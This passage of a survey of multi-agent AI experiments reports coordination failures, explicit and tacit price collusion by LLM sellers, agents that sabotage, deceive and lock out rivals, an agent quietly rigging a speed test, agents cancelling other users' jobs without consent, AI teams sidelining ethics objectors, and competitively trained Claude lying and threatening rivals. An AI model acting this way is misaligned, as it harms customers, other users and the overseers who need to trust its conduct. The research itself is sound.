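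Such habits can overload any resource the agents share. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but whether they use it well depends on the model and its instructions.

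*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can give different answers when they have a reason to. The researchers asked 16 models and a group of people for answers such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. Models were paired with copies of themselves and people with other people, and some had to match their partner while others had to avoid matching. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

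The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but their copies then chose the same obscure thing. If two agents choose independently and each gives answer i with probability pᵢ, they match with probability Σpᵢ². Choosing a letter uniformly at random would reduce this to 1/26, or about 4%, but an agent that names one letter half the time will match its copy at least 25% of the time. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Pairing different models had the same effects.

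Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found that a one-sentence warning could lead nearly all copies of a model to choose the same road. Fifty copies of a small GPT-5.4 model chose between two roads every day. A trip on a road chosen by n copies took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the same message and might crowd that road. About 96% of agents took the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes.

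The agents apparently expected others to follow the tip, and because they all reasoned alike, hardly any did. This left 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other. Switching to the emptier road would have cut a driver's trip from 95 minutes to 26, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. Claude and Gemini models moved in the same direction without getting stuck on one road, and groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split. Copies did better when they received different information. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 65 minutes when five received the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when all 20 saw the travel times.

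### Conventions that nobody planned

The same tendency to choose alike is useful when agents need a convention and it doesn't matter which one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent picked one of ten letters as a name, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. Agents remembered only their last five meetings and didn't know they were part of a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one name by about the 15th round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

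Groups settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only the names Q and M, new agents using Llama 3.1 picked each about half the time, so testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed a bias. A preference for M appeared by their third meeting. After two failed meetings in which they had tried both names, agents that had begun with M returned to it 85% of the time, while those that had begun with Q returned to Q only 45% of the time. Repeated across the group, this difference favoured M.

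Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing name, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact thresholds are mainly of historical interest.

Agents can reach agreement even without a reward for it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, repeatedly showed one agent everyone else's choice between two meaningless options and asked it to choose again. If m is the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, an agent chose the first with a probability of about

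P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% favour the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3 the figure is 77%, and the majority grows quickly.

Larger groups need a larger β, the measure of how strongly an agent follows the majority, to agree completely. Even when everyone agrees, an agent departs from the majority with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will usually have at least one dissenter unless β is above about (ln N)/2, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups stop reaching agreement at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest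 size tested.

In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo warns that agents with good values could settle into harmful collective behaviour through conformity alone. His experiment shows that agents conform, but it doesn't show that conformity causes harm, because neither option was better and no agent had information the others lacked. The hidden profile tests are more direct evidence that early agreement can lead a group to a wrong answer.

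### Responsibility for the whole

A group may also notice that something is wrong and do nothing about it. When people in a crowd fail to help in an emergency that each would have dealt with alone, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found signs of it in teams of Claude agents. They compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting proposals based on real US enforcement cases, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits when discriminatory lending would increase them.

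Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics. Human raters scored the ethics of the teams' proposals at 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap that the study's automated grader measured. In the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored ethics. When other agents objected, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including the objectors.

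Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) followed up with a larger set of remedies in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

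The experiment compared a single agent that wrote the whole program with a team in which a manager divided the program among eight coders who couldn't message each other. The share of cases caught was nearly 60 percentage points lower for teams using Claude Mythos Preview than for the single agent. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
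|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote for everyone before dividing the work. Either one alone gave uneven results, but together they brought teams' safety into the range of single agents' with every model. Having coders or the manager review each piece of work didn't close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible or requiring them to report concerns to the manager didn't close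 it either.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, which statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between them. Having a lead restored the checking, but the document didn't; it seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

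On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which wasn't statistically significant. The lead and document together still brought teams within a few points of a single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, whose team stayed 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding a document raised it further.

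A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treats everyone catches every case but also treats many people who don't need it. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their target because they think it reflects how an aligned decision-maker with all the information would handle the conflict between the goals. Coding agents that stick to their own part are also following instructions, as developers usually want. Appointing a lead allows one agent to go beyond its own part without encouraging all eight to rewrite each other's work.

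Shen and colleagues found that the gap nearly disappeared on the sepsis and consulting tasks when they replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, though not on the news task. They found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. The later study doesn't support the hope that better models alone will solve the problem. Mythos Preview, the most capable model it tested, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. The teams in the two studies had different rules for working together, so the model is only one possible reason for the different results.

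## Experiments with agents whose goals conflict

A team of agents with a shared goal can fix many of its failures by putting one agent in charge. Agents that serve different people may have no leader they would all accept. Each may also get a better result for the person it serves by withholding a fact, breaking a promise or taking more than its share.

### Games with known payoffs

Early tests of language models used simple games with two players and two choices each. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many such games over a fixed number of rounds. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, if GPT-4's partner defected even once, GPT-4 defected in every later round.

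The models did worse in games that required coordination. One such game, Battle of the Sexes, has the same structure as the example of two drivers who prefer different sides of the road. Players who meet repeatedly can take turns, so that each gets 2 in one round and 1 in the next. GPT-4 failed to take turns. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so it had failed partly because it didn't use predictions it could already make.

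*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reported that three models of that period were more cooperative than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Newer models defect when there is only one round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which everyone does worse by acting selfishly than by cooperating. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games.

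This is weak evidence that newer models are more selfish. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, which in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. GPT-4o's cooperation may also be partly due to confusion. In some cases it identified one action as better whatever the others did, but still picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable".

Some models still had trouble coordinating. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

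### Sellers that set prices

Competing sellers face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that their cooperation harms customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the rival was a program. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

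Each product costs 1 to make. The two products are similar but not identical, so the seller with the lower price attracts many of the customers but not all. The competitive price, at which each seller maximizes its profit for a single period given the other's price, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. Under the study's demand formula, each seller earns about 22 per period if both charge the competitive price and 34 if both charge the monopoly price. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, the first earns 41 and the second 20.

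The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set ended by telling the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.93, and to total profits near a monopolist's. When asked, the agents with the first instructions also said that lower prices sell more, so they weren't missing that information. Fish and colleagues found that the results held when demand varied randomly, when one firm's product was better, and when they used GPT-5.2.

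The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first set of instructions, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second set, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers that had the same wholesale costs and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

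Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided up the market.

### Collusion or parallel reasoning

The sellers with a private channel clearly colluded, because they wrote down their agreement. High prices are harder to interpret when the sellers exchange no messages. Each seller may be holding back because it expects a price cut to provoke a price war, as in the theory of repeated play. Or two copies of the same model may reason alike and choose the same high price, without either considering retaliation. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as learning programs producing prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to, which covers both cases.

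An agent that retaliates would lower its price after a rival does. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first instructions cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, and the effect roughly halved in each period after that. An agent with the second instructions cut its price by only about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

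But a seller's reaction to its rival is poor evidence of collusion on its own, because a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does. Near the competitive price in this market, the best response to a 10-cent cut is a cut of about 4 cents, which is larger than the cuts the agents made. In Garra's experiment, the agents that reacted more strongly to each other also charged less.

Fish and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing the agents' plans. In each period, an agent wrote down its plans for the next one. The researchers returned to an early point in a finished run, replaced these plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. This raised prices by an average of 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. Expectations about a price war therefore affect prices, but the effect is small compared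 with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although the agents may have considered one without writing it down.

A clearer test would pair sellers that are unlikely to reason alike. Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different instructions and still found high prices, but both firms used the same model. Garra added a third seller that chose its prices at random, around the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. Adding any third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, but the two language models priced even lower, averaging 1.33 with the first instructions. This suggests high prices depended partly on having a competitor that responded to their prices, though the third seller also took customers, so the test can't fully separate the two effects.

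Cooperation can also break down because agents reason alike. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

A regulator may not need to know which explanation is right, because a penalty on high prices can work in either case. Banning private messages works only against explicit agreements. Garra compared two remedies using the first instructions, under which prices had averaged 1.73. A warning that the market was being monitored reduced the average to 1.58. A penalty that deducted expected damages from the profits of sellers that kept prices high reduced it to 1.51. The agents' plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed the penalty, so they seem to have responded only to lower profits. These differences are provisional because each version was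 run only seven times. A real regulator would also have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Sellers can all make a profit at once, but some instructions make it impossible for every agent to succeed. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. The agents worked on separate machines and didn't know at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

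All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, using increasingly aggressive methods that included deception and locking each other out. Anthropic sorted the results into four kinds. A run could end by force, when one agent shut out the others; by passivity, when all but one gave up; or in a truce that all three accepted. In the fourth kind, the run did not end.

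Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to intervene.

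Skill at sabotage and willingness to settle were separate qualities. The Mythos models were often good enough at sabotage to lock the others out, and in some runs they did so, then restored access and agreed to a truce. A more capable agent can therefore do more damage before it decides to stop. Anthropic suspects that willingness to settle depends on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

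A truce may not be fair, or what the agents' principals would want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the programs for speed and keep the fastest. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own program, and reminded itself not to let the others notice. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. Asking a person is slower, but only someone with authority over all three agents can decide which instruction to set aside.

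Every agent in a run was a copy of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Mythos 5 agent could reach a truce with an agent less willing to compromise.

### One agent for each user

Most conflicts between users are milder, because their requests compete but allow a reasonable compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 such scenarios in four simulated settings. It compared a single agent that served every user (a coordinator) with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other.

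In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that couldn't cover all their jobs. For example, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that required 288 million. In another, four programmers each wanted a correction included in a software release, but there wasn't time to test every correction. In the third, urgent patients called a clinic whose calendar was full, so an agent had to reschedule another patient's routine appointment. The table gives the percentage of the best possible value achieved in the first two settings, and the success rate for the clinic.

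| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked travel, and one member had a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

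The reasons differed between settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the group's score might prefer agents that cancel other users' jobs.

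Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped the Claude teams at every size. A lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. In the software release, the teams had been merging corrections in an order that had little to do with how valuable the corrections were. Once the researchers told Opus 5 agents the release manager's priorities, the agents did about as well without a lead as with one. In both settings, the agents mainly lacked an agreed ranking of whose work mattered most.

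At the clinic, teams did worse than their coordinators partly because facts about a patient could arrive over several calls. When they did, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded 57% of the time and its coordinator 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, that gap shrank from 36 points to 4, but Opus 5's team was still about 12 points behind its coordinator. Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's routine appointment.

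Sending messages didn't help Opus 5 at the clinic. In the runs that allow a comparison, its teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without a message channel and 69.5% with one. Agents without the channel could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them enough information.

Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, finish booking before ending the call and act on facts they heard from other callers. The success rate rose to 95.3% for the Opus 5 team and 91.8% for the Sonnet 5 team, well above the coordinators' rates in the table. The coordinators had not received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator for this work.

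In the group orders, the problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of runs it paid before reading it. When Opus 5's failed runs were simply repeated, 45.5% succeeded. Appointing a lead to place the order did no better, but blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. Agents also often reversed each other's edits, and in more than half of the Claude teams' runs an agent made an unsupported claim about somebody. The researchers didn't establish that either behavior lowered the success rate.

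These settings don't separate the effects of conflicting interests from those of missing information, because only the coordinator sees every request. The scores are also based on the assumption that a good agent serves the whole group. An agent that lets more valuable work go ahead of its own in the queue raises the group's score, but its user may reasonably object unless everyone agreed beforehand to how the work is ranked.

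### Training for competition

Training agents to protect their users' interests can make them treat others badly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents run competing vending-machine businesses. According to Anderson, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation after Anthropic introduced training meant to make it more resistant to hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this conduct to the combination of that training and training on business tasks. The conduct disappeared in Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic left out both kinds of training.

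Opus 4.8 may have differed from earlier models in other ways, but this is still better evidence about the cause than a comparison of finished models from different companies. Removing the training also has a downside if it leaves Claude easier for other agents to cheat. Anderson warns that training agents only to cooperate is also risky, because an agent that readily adopts a group's goals is more likely to join large-scale collusion.

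### Testing ways to make cooperation pay

Another approach is to change the game so that selfish agents gain by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways to do this on the six models that had mostly defected in single games.

In the version with repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so they played five rounds on average. In the version with reputation, players changed partners every round but could see what a new partner had done recently.

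The third method was a mediator, a published rule to which players could delegate their decision. For example, the rule could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to this mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.

The fourth method was a contract that required payments between players. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 1.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does,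 and any payment above 1 has this effect.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them, and then played under the winning proposal. In the table, 0% is what players would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Method | All six models equally common | After users switch |
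|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, simple | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation between rational players, so the large differences between their results come from how the models behave. Reputation worked badly because the models didn't reward a good one. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Giving them more information about a partner's past made the results worse. Making further rounds more likely should have encouraged cooperation, but it also made the results worse.

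Mediators worked less well than contracts at first because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to hand their decisions over to the mediator. This gap nearly disappeared once users could switch away from those models. But in single games, switching removed the more cooperative models and left everyone worse off. Competition between models can therefore support or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules of the game.

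Contracts don't guarantee that players share the gains equally. Averaged over all partners, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56% on the table's scale under contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%. A player can earn more than 100% because contracts allow payments between players. Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude was sometimes too generous to players that defected.

The games were small, and the software always enforced the mediator's rule and the contract's payments. Agents trading on the open internet would need an escrow service or a court to enforce them. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same methods could help agents collude.

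The study didn't test programs that read each other's code, which in theory can sustain cooperation even in a game played only once. It suggests games between such programs for future work. These would show whether language models can write programs that cooperate with an unfamiliar author's code without letting that author exploit them.

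## Experiments in which one of the agents is a person

Two programs can read each other's code, but an assistant has to work out what a person wants from what that person says and does. People also act differently when they know an assistant is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value, and both players know this.

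An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP that is easier to solve than most because the person's goal, θ, is the only private information. A planner can find the best pair of policies by solving a single-agent problem whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ. The robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for θ, not the order of past events. But this calculation assumes that someone can give both players their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way, and leave open how the two would arrive at matching policies.

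### How a choice becomes a signal

In the paper's main example, which its co-author Stuart Russell later retold in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot, which is much faster, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

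If the robot didn't exist, the person would make two paperclips whenever θ was above 0.5 and two staples whenever it was below. She would have no reason to make one of each unless θ was exactly 0.5. With the robot watching, her choice also affects what it makes:

| The person makes | The robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
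| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so if she were working alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 staples, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

One of each is her best choice when 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's responses are also optimal. If it sees one of each, it expects θ to be about 0.5, so 50 of each is worth more than 90 of either. If it sees two paperclips, it expects θ to be about 0.78, so 90 paperclips are best. She has no reason to mislead the robot, because it is trying to maximise her payoff. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,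 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies this as the main difference from signalling games in general.

The signal fails if the robot is wrong about how the person chooses. For example, a person who values a paperclip at 0.9 might make two staples because she assumes that the faster robot will make the paperclips. The robot takes the staples as evidence of what she likes and makes 90 more, which are worth 9 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. This happens even though both players want the same thing and each follows a sensible rule, as with the drivers who keep to different sides of the road.

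Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned by watching someone move around a grid. When the demonstrator maximised only her own reward, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The robot did better when she took its learning into account and visited several good areas. It learned most when it expected her to be fairly competent but not perfect. If it expected random moves, it learned nothing from them, and if it expected perfect ones, it could not distinguish between the many goals that would have led to the same path. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same teaching behaviour in solutions to larger games.

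### Mistaking a worker for a teacher

Real people may teach the robot, or they may just do the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied which assumption is safer for the robot to make. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass.

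Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour lowers this probability to 1/3. A robot that expects teaching concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person wasn't teaching, the second robot may now be certain of something false, whereas if the person was teaching, the first robot is only less sure than it could have been.

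Milli and Dragan proved that this holds for every game with a shared payoff. They call the first robot literal and the second pedagogic, and use the same words for the people each robot expects. The four possible pairs always rank as follows, though some may tie:

1. Pedagogic robot and pedagogic person
2. Literal robot and pedagogic person
3. Literal robot and literal person
4. Pedagogic robot and literal person

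A pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with her as a literal robot does. A pedagogic person changes her behaviour only in ways that help a literal robot, so a literal robot does at least as well with her as with a literal person. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pedagogic robot does. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one therefore does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

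Milli and Dragan then used recorded moves from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or lose them points. Some knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus based on how well the learner did. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot paired with people who weren't teaching guessed the tiles less accurately than the literal robot paired with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was no more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan suggest this is because people differ in how much they teach, and they found some evidence for it. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

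### Cooking and building with people

Early experiments with human partners mostly used the cooking game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained by self-play did worse with people than agents trained with a model of how people play. Self-play had prepared the agents for a partner who played as well as they did and in the same way.

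Training with a varied population of partners didn't fully solve the problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person might dislike onions and pick up only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied population kept adding onions anyway, which turned the person's tomato soup into a worthless mixture. The population presumably had no partners with this preference.

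*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reported a trial in which 25 people cooked with four agents. Only the agent trained to discover several conventions did better with them than an expert human partner did. The people followed a variety of conventions, so an agent that had learned just one would have suited only some of them.

People also change during a game. In Biswas and colleagues' trial with 25 people, the agent trained with adaptive partners delivered more dishes from one game to the next within a round, while the comparison agent's results stayed flat. Participants rated the first agent more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent adapting to the person rather than the reverse.

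Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) returned to assistance games in *AssistanceZero*. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint, but the assistant has to guess the design from the blocks the person places and removes. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

A standard learning algorithm failed at this because the assistant's guesses early in training were usually wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. Their assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, then searches through possible actions as a chess program does. Working with a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and reduced the person's block placements and removals from about 245 to 179.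 An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

The researchers then had people build the same house alone, with each of these assistants, and with an expert human helper. The new assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitating assistant 1.7, the new one 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They were particularly impressed by how the new assistant handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

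Giving both players the same payoff also removes a reason for the assistant to obstruct the person. In one variation, the researchers rewarded the standard algorithm only for the assistant's own correct blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### The person, the AI or both

In the Minecraft experiment, the assistant couldn't have built the house alone, because it didn't know the design. On many other tasks, either the person or the AI could do all the work. A fair test of collaboration on those tasks has to compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone, much as a fair test of a team of agents compares the team with a single agent.

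*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that allow a comparison of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

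The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study used the same procedure for three tasks on which the AI was equally accurate. People were worse than the AI at one of these and better at another:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
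|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong either. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person received the AI's suggestion and made the final decision, so the loss may come partly from this arrangement.

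Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. The update combines 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the comparisons include the AI working alone.

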